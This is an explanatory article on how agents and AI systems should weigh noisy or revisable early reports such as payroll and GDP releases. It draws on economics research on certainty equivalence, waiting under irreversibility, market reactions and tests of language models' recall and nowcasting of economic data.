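If the bank ignored the errors and used the responses in the first row, inflation and output were less stable in the model than in reality.

The two results are consistent because they concern different inputs. Svensson and Woodford's bank responds to its best estimate, which already has as much noise removed as possible. Orphanides's simple rule responds to the raw figure, so its response has to be smaller to allow for the noise. A bank that puts a weight of 0.40 on the raw output gap and responds to the result with a coefficient of 2.61 has a total response to the raw gap of 1.04, about the same as in the second row. Orphanides makes this point himself. His rule combines estimation and decision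 in one step, but it can't use older data to filter the new figure.

An agent that has already discounted a report for noise should therefore not discount its action for the same noise. In the GDP example, an agent that moved its estimate 69 percent of the way to the reported figure, and then took only 69 percent of the action that the estimate called for, would be acting as if the weight were 0.48, which is too low under a quadratic loss.

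Orphanides argued in a later paper that the Federal Reserve of the 1970s would have done better to ignore the output gap and respond only to inflation. Svensson and Woodford disagree. They find that a noisy measure should get a small weight, and zero weight only when it contains no information. Jääskelä and Yates (2005), in *Monetary policy and data uncertainty*, studied simple rules for a bank whose inflation figures are exact and whose output figures become more accurate with age. The lesson, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, is that the worse the current output data are, the more weight the bank should give to inflation and older output data. The wholesaler's agent could likewise give more weight to the unemployment rate or its own sales, rather than just reacting less to everything.

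### When the best estimate is not enough

Certainty equivalence requires a loss function that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a wholesaler's losses are rarely symmetric. Suppose an agent orders saucepans for a wholesaler that loses 12 dollars on each missed sale and 4 dollars on each unsold pan. The agent should order another pan as long as the chance of selling it is above 4/(12 + 4), or 25 percent. If the agent expects demand for 10,000 pans, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1,500, it should order about 11,000. If poorer data raised the standard deviation to 3,000, it should order about 12,000.

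Worse information thus leads to a bigger order here, but it would lead to a smaller one if the two costs were swapped. In general, an uncertain agent should lean toward the less harmful mistake, even when that means taking the larger action.

Uncertainty about an action's effect is another exception, and it usually does call for restraint. Lubik and Titcomb call this the Brainard principle, after a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard. Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 surplus pans, and each dollar off the price sells another 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If losses are quadratic, the best price cut is 1,000 × 100/(100² + 50²), or 8 dollars, although 10 dollars would clear the stock on average. The best cut is smaller because each extra dollar off makes total sales less certain. Orphanides stresses that noise in the data is a different reason for caution, and an agent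 may have either reason without the other.

Filtering can also backfire if the agent is large enough to influence what it measures. Lubik and Titcomb describe a model in which a central bank weighs each new figure by its past reliability, just as the formula recommends. If people start to believe inflation is lower than it is, some of that belief enters the bank's estimate. The bank cuts interest rates, and its response to actual inflation becomes so weak that it no longer corrects mistaken beliefs. In this model, the bank avoids the problem by responding to the data as published. Svensson and Woodford (2001), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information*, found that when the public knows things the bank doesn't, certainty equivalence still holds, but the bank can't estimate first and decide afterwards, because the two problems depend on each other. A kitchenware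 wholesaler is too small for either effect to arise.

Irreversible actions are the most important exception to certainty equivalence for an agent with early information. Certainty equivalence assumes a fixed decision date. If the agent could decide next week with better evidence, it has to compare acting now with acting later.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out this comparison for land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, but can never restore it. By the second period, the planner will know whether development or preservation is worth more. Developing now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Fisher writes the value of keeping the choice open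 as

average of (the better option in each case) − the better of (each option's average)

This can't be negative, because an agent that chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice it would have made without them. The result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk.

In the port example, the agent believes at 8:50 that there is a 70 percent chance that the terminal is on fire. It could immediately pay for non-refundable space through another port, which would gain the wholesaler $100,000 if the report is true and lose it $150,000 if the report is false. If the agent waits for the port authority to confirm or deny the report, other firms will take the cheapest space, and the gain will shrink to $80,000. But if the report is false, the agent won't book and the wholesaler will avoid the loss. Another carrier offers the same space and charges $10,000 for cancellation.

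| Choice | Report true (70%) | Report false (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book now, non-refundable | +100 | −150 | 25 |
| Wait for confirmation | +80 | 0 | 56 |
| Book now, cancel for 10 if false | +100 | −10 | 67 |

The non-refundable booking has a positive expected value, so an agent that only compared it with doing nothing would accept it. Waiting is worth more than twice as much. The cancellable booking is better still, because it secures the early price and risks only 10.

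How sure would the agent have to be before it made the non-refundable booking? Let *D* be the gain that it loses by waiting if the report is true, here 20, and *L* the loss that it can't recover if the report is false, here 150. Acting now beats waiting when

probability that the report is true > *L* / (*L* + *D*)

which is 150/170, or about 88 percent. Compared with doing nothing, the same booking breaks even at 60 percent. Between 60 and 88 percent, the agent should think the booking a good bet and still not make it yet. This is also where double counting does its damage. One copied article, mistaken for a second witness, would move the agent from 70 to 94 percent and over the threshold.

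In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983), Ben Bernanke derived the general rule for firms that build factories. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. At 70 percent, the wholesaler's expected loss is 14 from delay and 45 from a possible mistake, so the agent should wait.

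Under Bernanke's rule, only the cost of delay and the possible loss affect the timing, so a large possible gain is no reason to hurry. Suppose the booking would gain 1,000 if the report were true and waiting would still cost only 20 of that. Booking now has an expected value of 655 and waiting has one of 686. The difference is 31, as before, because the agent collects most of the gain either way.

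Fisher argues that the option value in the land model equals the value of the right to postpone in the theory of business investment. In the port example the two differ. If a late booking would still lose 150 on a false report, an agent that waited but learned nothing could expect 11, so the information is worth 56 − 11, or 45. The right to postpone is worth 56 − 25, or 31, because without it the agent would have booked at once. An agent deciding whether to wait needs the second figure. Fisher's derivation cancels terms that are equal only if the agent would hold back even without new information.

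All of this assumes that waiting will bring an answer. An OECD chapter lists the chance to learn more as a necessary third condition, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. Bernanke likewise notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if it will not shrink soon. The wholesaler's next payroll figure comes only after the factory's deadline, so unless the factory offers cancellation terms, the agent should order on its best estimate, adjusted for the costs of ordering too much or too little.

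The port authority may never answer. Suppose that it answers in time with probability *q*, and that its silence is not evidence either way. Without an answer, the agent can still book late for an expected 11. Waiting is then worth 56*q* + 11(1 − *q*), which exceeds 25 when *q* is above about 31 percent. The agent therefore needs some reason to expect an answer, but it doesn't need to be confident of getting one.

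Whether to wait also depends on how the agent learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the planner in Arrow and Fisher's model learns as time passes, regardless of whether anyone builds. Sometimes, though, an agent learns only by acting. If the wholesaler wants to know how a new pan will sell, it has to put some on the shelves, so a small trial order is better than waiting.

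### What an agent can undo

The cancellable booking was the best choice because its *L* was 10 instead of 150. An agent can often find such an act if it knows which of its tools have lasting effects. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts everything an AI agent can do into four classes. The table applies these classes to the port example and assumes, for comparison, that waiting costs 20 in each case.

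| Class | Definition | Wholesaler's example | *L* | Act now if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Read the port authority's page | 0 | 0% |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Put outgoing orders on hold in its own system | 1 | 5% |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but an acceptable repair | Book space with a cancellation fee | 10 | 33% |
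| Irreversible | No repair, or one that costs too much | Pay for non-refundable space | 150 | 88% |

(Programmers normally call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 20 dollars would qualify, although it changes the world. Zhai and colleagues apply the word to acts such as reading a file or querying a database, which change nothing.)

They then prove what they call the irreversibility cost principle, which concerns an agent whose instructions change after it has done something that conflicts with the new ones. An idempotent act needs no repair, and a reversible one needs only its undo step. A compensable act needs repair that no planning method can avoid, and after an irreversible act the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. Each case follows almost directly from the definition of its class, but the principle matters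 in practice because even a more capable model can't unsend an email. Developers who want a more flexible agent therefore have to give it better tools, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations, or have it put off the irreversible steps.

Zhai and colleagues treat users' changes of mind in the middle of a task as unpredictable. A revised report creates the same difficulty by turning a sensible act into a wrong one, but the agent often knows that a revision is coming and sometimes knows the date. It can then choose acts that it can still cancel after that date, such as the spring order if the factory allows free cancellation until 15 January.

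Their distinction between the agent's own state and the state of the world also fits this problem. An agent can always remove a retracted report from its working context, the text it currently reasons from, but this does not undo an email it sent because of that report. Since beliefs are easy to revise, an agent does not need to protect itself by refusing to update. It can update its estimate fully on a credible early report and be careful only about what it does next.

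The class of an act gives only a rough idea of how much the agent could lose by taking it. At 70 percent, the booking with a cancellation fee beats waiting as long as the fee is below about 47. With a fee of 60, the booking is still compensable, but the agent should wait. Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that sends bank transfers would score 0.9, although it could empty the account. If the agent uses its tools about equally often, the ratio indicates how often it might run into losses it can't avoid, but not how large they would be.

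### Reports without an error record

The calculations above used numbers that an agent seldom has for breaking news. Nobody has measured how often dockworkers misjudge fires, and if the agent invents a likelihood ratio of 7, the resulting 70 percent only looks precise.

Part of the reply is that the weight doesn't have to be very accurate, so a rough idea of the error is much better than none. In the GDP example, the right weight was 0.69. If the agent overestimated the standard deviation of the error by half, it would use a weight of 0.5, and its typical mistake (the square root of the expected squared mistake) would grow by only about 8 percent. Giving the release full weight would increase the typical mistake by 20 percent, and ignoring the release would increase it by 80 percent.

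The agent can get a rough idea of how reliable a report is from a *reference class*, a set of similar past reports with known outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues do this for statistics by treating past revisions as representative of the uncertainty in the latest figures. They warn that this approach fails if the statistical agency changes its methods or if a survey's respondents stop being typical. To build a reference class for news, someone would have to record claims when they are published and check them later, including the ones that turned out to be right.

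When an outlet has a short record, one new report can noticeably change the estimate of its reliability. Bernanke illustrates one way to learn from such records with an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate, and each new outcome adds a marble. If an outlet was right in 7 of 10 early reports, one more false report lowers the estimate from 70 to 64 percent. If it was right in 70 of 100, the estimate falls only to 69 percent. Bernanke proved that, at the same estimated probability, an investor should make a smaller irreversible commitment when the urn holds fewer marbles, because the estimate could still change a good deal. The wholesaler could apply this when it decides how heavily to rely on an outlet for the season.

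Every report belongs to many classes, and choosing among them is a harder problem. The 8:30 story is a single-source report, a report about an industrial accident and a report from this particular local site. Suppose that half of the reports in the first class were true and 85 percent of those in the last. No formula determines which figure is right, so the agent can keep the whole range from 50 to 85 percent and check it against the thresholds. Because the whole range is below 88 percent, the agent should not pay for the non-refundable space. It is also above 33 percent, so booking with a cancellation fee of 10 is better than waiting. The agent needs a more precise estimate only when a threshold falls inside the range, and it then knows what further evidence would be worth looking for.

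If even a range of probabilities is hard to defend, the agent can compare worst cases. One way is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less a choice earned than the best choice in hindsight would have. In the port example, the maximum regret is 150 for the non-refundable booking (if the report is false), 20 for waiting (if it is true), and 10 for the cancellable booking. The agent therefore picks the cancellable booking, without using any probabilities.

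Such a rule can discount information far too heavily. If the only choices were to wait or to pay for non-refundable space, an agent following it would always wait, even after the port authority and three reporters at the gate had confirmed the fire. At a probability of 99 percent, the booking is worth 97.5 and waiting 79.2. Planning for the worst case may not produce smaller steps either, a point Orphanides credits to the economist Thomas Sargent, who made it about policymakers guarding against the worst possible model of the economy. The agent can limit the damage by considering only the probabilities that its evidence allows. If these run from 95 to 99 percent, the non-refundable booking beats waiting at every one, so the agent should book.

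## How markets, policymakers and the public respond to early reports

Bond traders, central bankers and newspaper readers had to decide how far to trust early reports long before AI agents did. If experienced people with money at stake discount first releases by roughly the amount the weight formula gives, an agent could learn from their behaviour. The evidence is mostly observational, so researchers can see what people did after a report but usually not what they believed, and couldn't control how reliable the report was.

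### Bond traders and the payroll report

When employers add more jobs than forecasters expected, bond traders tend to expect higher inflation. Bond prices then fall, and yields (the annual return to someone who buys at the new price) rise. If traders follow the weight formula, a payroll report should move yields by

change in yield = *s* × *k* × (first release − forecast)

where *k* is the weight and *s* is the effect on yields of a change in what traders believe about employment. A more accurate survey should raise *k*, so the same surprise should move yields further.

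*Do Markets Respond More to More Reliable Labor Market Data?* (Krueger and Fortson, 2003) tested this prediction. Between early 1979 and early 1996, BLS increased the number of replies behind its first payroll estimate from 68,000 to 239,000, and the estimate's typical error fell from 121,000 jobs in 1979 to 71,000 in 1994. Krueger and Fortson compared forecasts and first releases with the later benchmark counts and calculated that the ideal weight on the release rose from 0.54 in 1979 to 0.61 in 1985 and 0.70 in 1996.

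On 211 release days from 1985 to 2002, 200,000 more jobs than expected raised the 30-year Treasury yield by an average of about 6 basis points, or 0.06 percentage points. But the reaction did not grow as the survey improved. The estimates imply about 11 basis points for 1985–1989 and 5 for 1990–2002, and yields did not react at all in the last two years. A longer sample, which went back to 1979 and used the researchers' own forecast, also showed no sign of a stronger reaction.

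Krueger and Fortson doubted that traders were unaware of the survey's improvement, because BLS published the sample size regularly and the press had covered the changes. They also considered whether traders had better information from elsewhere and so needed the survey less, but professional forecasts had not come any closer to the benchmark counts. They concluded that investors had failed to respond rationally to the change in reliability, but could not tell whether investors gave the report too much weight or too little.

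That conclusion depends on *s*, which nobody observed. The ideal weight rose by about 15 percent between 1985 and 1996, while the reaction fell by half. Traders are unlikely to have treated a better survey as a much worse one, so *s* probably fell, and a large enough fall in *s* would hide a correct increase in *k*. Krueger and Fortson had expected *s* to rise, if anything, because many observers thought the Federal Reserve began watching employment more closely in the mid-1980s.

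*Bayesian Learning in Financial Markets* (Hautsch and Hess, 2004; journal version 2007) compared months instead of decades. Hautsch and Hess measured the price of Treasury bond futures every two minutes around 128 payroll releases from 1991 to 2002. For each month, they estimated the precision of the coming release from the size of past revisions, allowing for seasonal patterns. They estimated the precision of traders' prior from how closely analysts' forecasts agreed. From these two estimates they calculated *k* for each release, and they called a release precise if its *k* was at or above the median.

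A surprise of a given size moved prices about 38 to 44 percent more when the release was precise. The difference remained when good news for bondholders was separated from bad news, which generally had a larger effect. Prices finished reacting within about four minutes.

Hautsch and Hess suggest that Krueger and Fortson missed the effect because daily prices move a lot for unrelated reasons, and because a time trend is a crude measure of reliability. The second point is mistaken, since Krueger and Fortson calculated the weight from the actual sample size. Noise in daily prices better explains the lack of an increase, but it doesn't easily explain a fall by half. A more important difference is that precise and imprecise months alternate within the same twelve years in Hautsch and Hess's data, so a slow change in *s* would affect both groups about equally. Traders may also notice when last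 month's figure needed a large revision but overlook a gradual improvement over fifteen years.

This result is weaker evidence of discounting than it looks, because *k* is also high in months when analysts disagree and the prior is therefore vague. Traders who believed that every payroll release was equally reliable would still react more in those months. Hautsch and Hess did not separately report how much of the difference came from the reliability of the release, which is the part that matters for an agent deciding how to treat a source.

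Traders also have to estimate each release's reliability themselves, since agencies seldom publish it. Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2008), in *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision*, propose that traders infer it partly from the size of the surprise. A payroll figure half a million below the forecast is more likely to contain a mistake than one slightly below it, so it might deserve a smaller weight. Krueger and Fortson looked for a proportionally weaker response to large surprises in their daily data, but found that yields rose in proportion to the surprise.

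Their data show that traders had good reason to discount the first release. From 1985 to early 2001, the best prediction of the benchmark figure gave the first release and the forecast almost equal weight. Later data raised the release in 69 percent of the months when it was below the forecast and lowered it in 59 percent of the months when it was above. If this pattern still held, the wholesaler's agent should expect later data to raise the −6,000 figure toward the forecast.

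Neither team found a clear price reaction to the revisions of earlier months that BLS publishes in the same report, though Krueger and Fortson's estimate was too imprecise to show that traders ignored the revisions. The report of 4 December 2026 revised September and October down by a combined 78,000 jobs, while November's figure was 96,000 below the forecast. An agent that had learned from market reactions to look only at the headline figure would have missed almost half of the bad news.

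### Interest rates set on early data

Central bankers receive the same early figures and have to set interest rates before the revisions arrive. To see how much this matters, Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, rebuilt the information that the Federal Reserve had in each quarter from 1987 to 1992. His main source was the Greenbook, a staff forecast prepared for each policy meeting and published five years later. He put these figures into a well-known rule by the economist John Taylor:

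interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor had shown that this rule closely matched the Fed's actual decisions, but he had used revised data that the Fed could not have seen at the time. The table gives averages over the 24 quarters, in percent. The recommended rates come from applying the rule to the averages above them.

| | Data at the time | Data from late 1994 |
|---|---|---|
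| Inflation | 3.46 | 3.76 |
| Output gap | −1.25 | −0.23 |
| Rate recommended by the rule | 5.57 | 6.53 |

Revised data raised the recommended rate by an average of 0.96 percentage points, with each input accounting for about half of the increase. The difference reached 1.99 points in one quarter, and its standard deviation was 0.58 points, slightly more than the 0.54 for quarterly changes in the actual interest rate. The recommendation for a given quarter changed by as much as 1.7 points within a year.

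The Fed's actual rate averaged 6.79 percent, much closer to the recommendation from revised data. But the Fed was not following Taylor's rule, and a central bank that simply wanted lower inflation would also have set a higher rate, so this does not show that the Fed recognized that the early figures were too gloomy. Orphanides found that a different rule, based on the staff's forecasts of inflation and the output gap up to a year ahead, described the Fed's decisions slightly better. If that is right, the Fed used early figures to make a forecast and then acted on it, much as an agent should estimate first and decide afterwards. Six years of data are too few to be sure, and the forecast-based rule's advantage disappeared with revised data.

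Judging past decisions by revised data can reverse the explanation for them. In revised data, the Fed's rate in 1992 was below the rule's recommendation, and some observers explained that the Fed was helping an economy held back by financial problems. In the data available at the time, the rate was above the recommendation throughout 1992, so there was no unusually low rate to explain. The 2001 journal version also warns that revised data give a misleading description of past policy.

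*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) calculates that Taylor's rule, applied to the data published at the time, would have set interest rates close to the Fed's actual rates in the 1970s, a decade of high inflation. Policymakers who trusted early estimates of the output gap too much would have set rates like these, but the Fed could have chosen them for other reasons.

### Announcement errors as experiments

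If BEA accidentally overstates growth and firms respond by hiring and investing more, the error itself affects the economy. Economists have therefore treated announcement errors as natural experiments, events outside a researcher's control that change what people believe more or less at random. In one large error, BEA first reported 1.3 percent growth for the third quarter of 1992 and later revised it to 4.1 percent.

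In an early study, Oh and Waldman (1990) compared errors in the US index of leading indicators from 1976 to 1988 with later industrial production. According to *Data Revisions as Shocks* (Cotton, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2018), the errors as a whole had a limited effect, but the part that remained until later revisions generally had a stronger one. That would make sense if producers had seen the quick corrections before they acted. Rodríguez Mora and Schulstad (2007) found that, from 1967 to 1991, the true growth rate did not help predict future growth once they accounted for the rate the government had first announced. Future growth seemed to depend on what people had heard about the economy rather than on what had actually happened.

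In a preliminary paper, Cotton and colleagues show why this may be an illusion. Using data from 1965 to 2016, they at first found a similar effect. With past GDP growth held constant, overstating growth by one point was followed by 0.30 points of extra growth in the next quarter and raised professional forecasters' estimates for that quarter by 0.37 points. But when they also controlled for recent consumption, investment and industrial production, the effect on growth became −0.16 points and the effect on forecasts 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero.

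Industrial production can help predict both the error in BEA's announcement and the next quarter's growth. The error is therefore not random, but partly a sign of where the economy was already heading. Cotton and colleagues conclude that too little random variation remains to measure the effect of early announcements, not that the effect is zero.

Masolo and Paccagnini (2015), in *Identifying Noise Shocks*, try to isolate that variation with a statistical model of the economy. They count as noise only the part of an early release that is unrelated to the final value, and assume that people can't react to it until after the release is published. In their results, an overly optimistic growth figure raises output and lowers unemployment for some time, but the effects are about a tenth as large as those of an ordinary change in demand. Noise explains about 5 to 8 percent of the fluctuations in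 output growth and unemployment. Their method can remove only the errors that the model's variables can predict, so Cotton and colleagues' objection could still apply.

Mitra (2023) instead uses professional forecasters' errors about current growth, and assumes that noise affects expected growth more than actual growth. Using forecast errors comes closer to measuring beliefs, but the assumption partly determines the answer.

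The effect of early errors is clearer when a formula determines the response. Cotton and colleagues cite work by Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis on US states where the length of unemployment benefits depended on the reported unemployment rate. If a state's first figure was too high, its unemployed received benefits for longer. Such a rule gives the first release full weight, however inaccurate past first releases have been. An agent told to cut orders whenever payrolls fall would do the same.

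### Two false headlines

On 23 April 2013, at about 1:07 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1 percent within roughly three minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. The AP and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

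The 2013 AP tweet was a deliberate falsehood, so the AP's record of honest mistakes was little help in judging it. The market's 1 percent fall doesn't show that traders believed the tweet. The Dow fell 7.1 percent on the first day of trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If traders in 2013 expected a similar fall should the tweet prove true, they would have produced a 1 percent fall by giving it a probability of about 14 percent. A few traders who believed it completely could also have caused the fall by selling while the others weren't trading.

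The mistake in the second episode began with an interview on the morning of 7 April 2025, when stocks were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. A Fox News host asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., accounts on X claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's headline. The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7 percent that morning, was soon up by 3.4 percent. By about 10:40 the White House had called the story fake news. CNBC corrected it, Reuters withdrew its report, and the index lost most of the gain, closing down 0.2 percent.

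As with the copied port story, every version came from one source, in this case a misreported interview. Checking the recording would have taken little effort. But an agent that learned from this to ignore news of a tariff pause would have done badly two days later, when Trump announced a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries but not China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent that day.

The role of automated trading in both episodes is uncertain. By 2013, some trading firms used software that read news and social media, and Bloomberg had added tweets to its terminals less than three weeks before the hack. Such programs could have sold on the words "explosions" and "White House" before a person finished reading them. Programs that follow prices rather than news could have sold because the market was already falling. Firms that normally offer to buy could also have withdrawn their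 offers, which makes prices fall further even with few sellers. The 2025 rally lasted long enough for people to take part, and many traders watch CNBC.

Prices alone don't distinguish these causes, because the record of a trade doesn't include the reason for it. US regulators published a detailed reconstruction of the "flash crash" of May 2010, but no comparable public account seems to exist for either false headline, so it is unsafe to cite either one as proof that machines act on false news more readily than people do.

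### After the correction

Prices recovered quickly from both headlines, but readers often do not fully abandon a claim after it is corrected. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why there had been so much smoke, many people still mentioned the paint, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

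*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of a false claim. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of −0.05 where zero would mean that the correction had worked completely, and it was only just distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.045). Corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. All three are common with breaking news. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim.

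A withdrawn report can reasonably keep some influence. In the port example, the dockworker's report raised the probability of a terminal fire from 25 to 70 percent. If he withdraws it and the agent fully believes the withdrawal, the probability should return to 25 percent, not to zero, because the smoke is still there. If the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the withdrawal is a mistake, the probability should be 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 70, or 34 percent. A researcher needs to know how far the reader trusted the correction before calling the remaining belief an error.

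### Discounting or inattention

Suppose a payroll surprise would move yields by 12 basis points if traders trusted it fully, but it deserves only half weight. If every trader gives it half weight, yields move by 6 basis points. Yields also move by about 6 if traders with half the money take the figure at face value and the rest never look at it. An agent trained on market reactions would learn the same weight from both markets, even though nobody in the second had judged the report's reliability.

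If a survey becomes more reliable, careful traders should react more to it, while traders in the other market should react as before. Krueger and Fortson's idea was therefore a good one, but because the change in *s* is unobserved, their result fits either market. Hautsch and Hess's result fits careful discounting better, but traders who responded only to their own uncertainty could also have produced it. In the wider economy, the small effect of noise that Masolo and Paccagnini found could mean that firms discount early GDP figures sensibly, or that most firms don't read them.

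To tell these apart, a researcher would have to show people the same number with different error records and ask each person for an estimate before and after seeing it. Traders and central bankers have never worked under those conditions.

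## How language models handle revised economic data

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they could never do with traders. But a model learns from text written at many dates. It may have read a first release, several later revisions and a history book with the final figure, often without labels to tell them apart.

### Mixed-up vintages

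In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall US economic statistics without searching the web. They asked for each quarter's figure ten times and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for annualized GDP growth.

They also asked for GDP growth in two ways, once as first released and once after all revisions. They then compared the answers for 1980 to 2019 with both published figures and calculated which mixture of the two best fit the answers.

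| What they asked for | First release in the mixture | Revised value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 66% | 34% |
| Revised value | 41% | 59% |

Suppose BEA first put a quarter's growth at 1.3 percent and later raised it to 4.1. With these shares, the model would give 2.3 percent as the first release and 3.0 as the revised value, so the revision would appear one-fourth its real size. Individual answers also missed the best mixture by around 1.4 points. An agent that tried to rebuild the revision record from memory would get mostly noise, so it should download the archive.

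The model appears to mix first releases with revised values, probably because much of its training text doesn't say which vintage it quotes. Some of the apparent mixing might also come from intermediate estimates, since a model that recalled BEA's third estimate could produce similar results in this test. For the 2010s, the model recalled first releases with a typical error of 0.55 points, more accurately than it recalled revised values. Crane and colleagues suggest that online news, which mostly covers first releases, may explain this.

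The model also made mistakes about when agencies had published their data. Crane and colleagues asked it to name the latest month available for each of 13 statistics as of 5 p.m. on each day in a 60-week period from January 2014. On 20.2 percent of days, most of its answers for at least one statistic named a month for which the agency had not yet published data. In early January 2015, for example, it treated the December jobs report as already out. BLS would normally have published that report on the 2nd but waited until the 9th.

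The opposite mistake, naming an old month when data for a newer one was out, was even more common. The model's output sometimes included the explanation that it was being "conservative". When the researchers told it to name the new month if it was at least 51 percent sure, its accuracy rose for construction spending and fell for consumer prices. An agent can avoid both mistakes by looking up the release calendar.

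Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024 and is several generations old, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same errors. Crane and colleagues note that by 2025 another team had measured more accurate recall, perhaps because it used a different model or different prompts.

### Forecasts made before the release

A language model can't have memorized a figure that nobody has published yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had four AI agents with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. Economists call such an estimate of the current or just-finished period a *nowcast*. The indicators, released from December 2025 to early May 2026, included GDP, payrolls, unemployment, consumer prices, retail sales and home sales.

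The main score compares the move in stock prices that each nowcast implies with the actual move around the release. The implied move is based on how strongly prices had reacted to surprises in that indicator since 2010. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, and up to 1 if it does better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
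| Bloomberg median | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| Statistical model using only each indicator's past | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5's lead over the economists is too small to distinguish from a tie. In simulated bets on GDP, three of the four agents also did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg median beat every agent.

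The agents reacted very differently to new information. When energy prices pushed inflation up to 3.3 percent in March 2026, GPT-5's last nowcast was exactly right, while Qwen3-80B's nowcasts stayed between 2.6 and 2.7 percent throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead overestimated GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025. Its nowcast was 4.24 percent, while economists expected 2.8 percent and BEA reported 1.4 percent.

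In a later test, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team in which a second agent independently checked the first one's numbers. The team scored +0.020 and the single agent −0.080, although the difference was not statistically significant. The team's nowcasts were about a quarter as far from the economists' median as the single agent's, and they departed from it in the right direction more often (54 percent of the time, against 38 percent). A forecaster who is right about the direction only half the time should stay close to the median, much as an agent should give little weight to a noisy report.

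### First or revised values as the target

Zhao and colleagues judged all these nowcasts against the official figure as first published, which for GDP was the advance estimate. Suppose one agent had forecast 3.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026 and another 4.2 percent. The first would have been closer in October, when BEA reported 3.4 percent, but the second would have been closer four weeks later, when BEA raised the figure to 4.3 percent.

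Before the release, the best forecast of the revised value is the best forecast of the first release plus the expected revision. GDP revisions have averaged +0.35 points since 1983, so an agent that expects BEA to announce 2.0 percent should answer 2.0 if the test uses first releases and 2.35 if it uses final values. If the agent can foresee an error in the first release, such as one caused by schools reporting their payrolls late, it should include that error when forecasting the first release and leave it out when forecasting the final value.

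After the release, the best estimate depends on which of the two targets the agent is predicting. In the earlier example of a noisy release, an agent with a prior of 2.0 percent saw a figure of 0.0 and correctly moved its estimate to 0.6. A test scored on first releases would count this discounting as an error of 0.6 points and give full marks to an agent that repeated the published number.

Final values also have drawbacks, because they arrive years later and include changes in definitions. *MACROCAST* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for economic data, instead scores forecasts against the vintage published about six months after the target date. For payrolls in November 2026, that vintage would include the late replies but not the February 2028 benchmark.

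### Real-time and revised inputs

A forecaster in 2010 had only the figures published by then, but researchers often train and test forecasting methods on today's revised data. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) tests whether using revised data makes machine learning look better than it is, but it covers older machine-learning methods, not language models.

By their count, agencies revised each monthly payroll figure since 2000 an average of 12.9 times and each quarterly GDP figure 10.3 times. The true averages are probably one lower, because the same count gives an average of 1.0 for an interest-rate measure that is never revised.

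Each method forecasts consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead and is retrained every month on either real-time or revised data. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for gradient boosting, the best machine-learning method, and for the Phillips curve, a traditional equation based on current inflation and unemployment. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees.

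| Months ahead | Gradient boosting, real-time | Gradient boosting, revised | Phillips curve, real-time | Phillips curve, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

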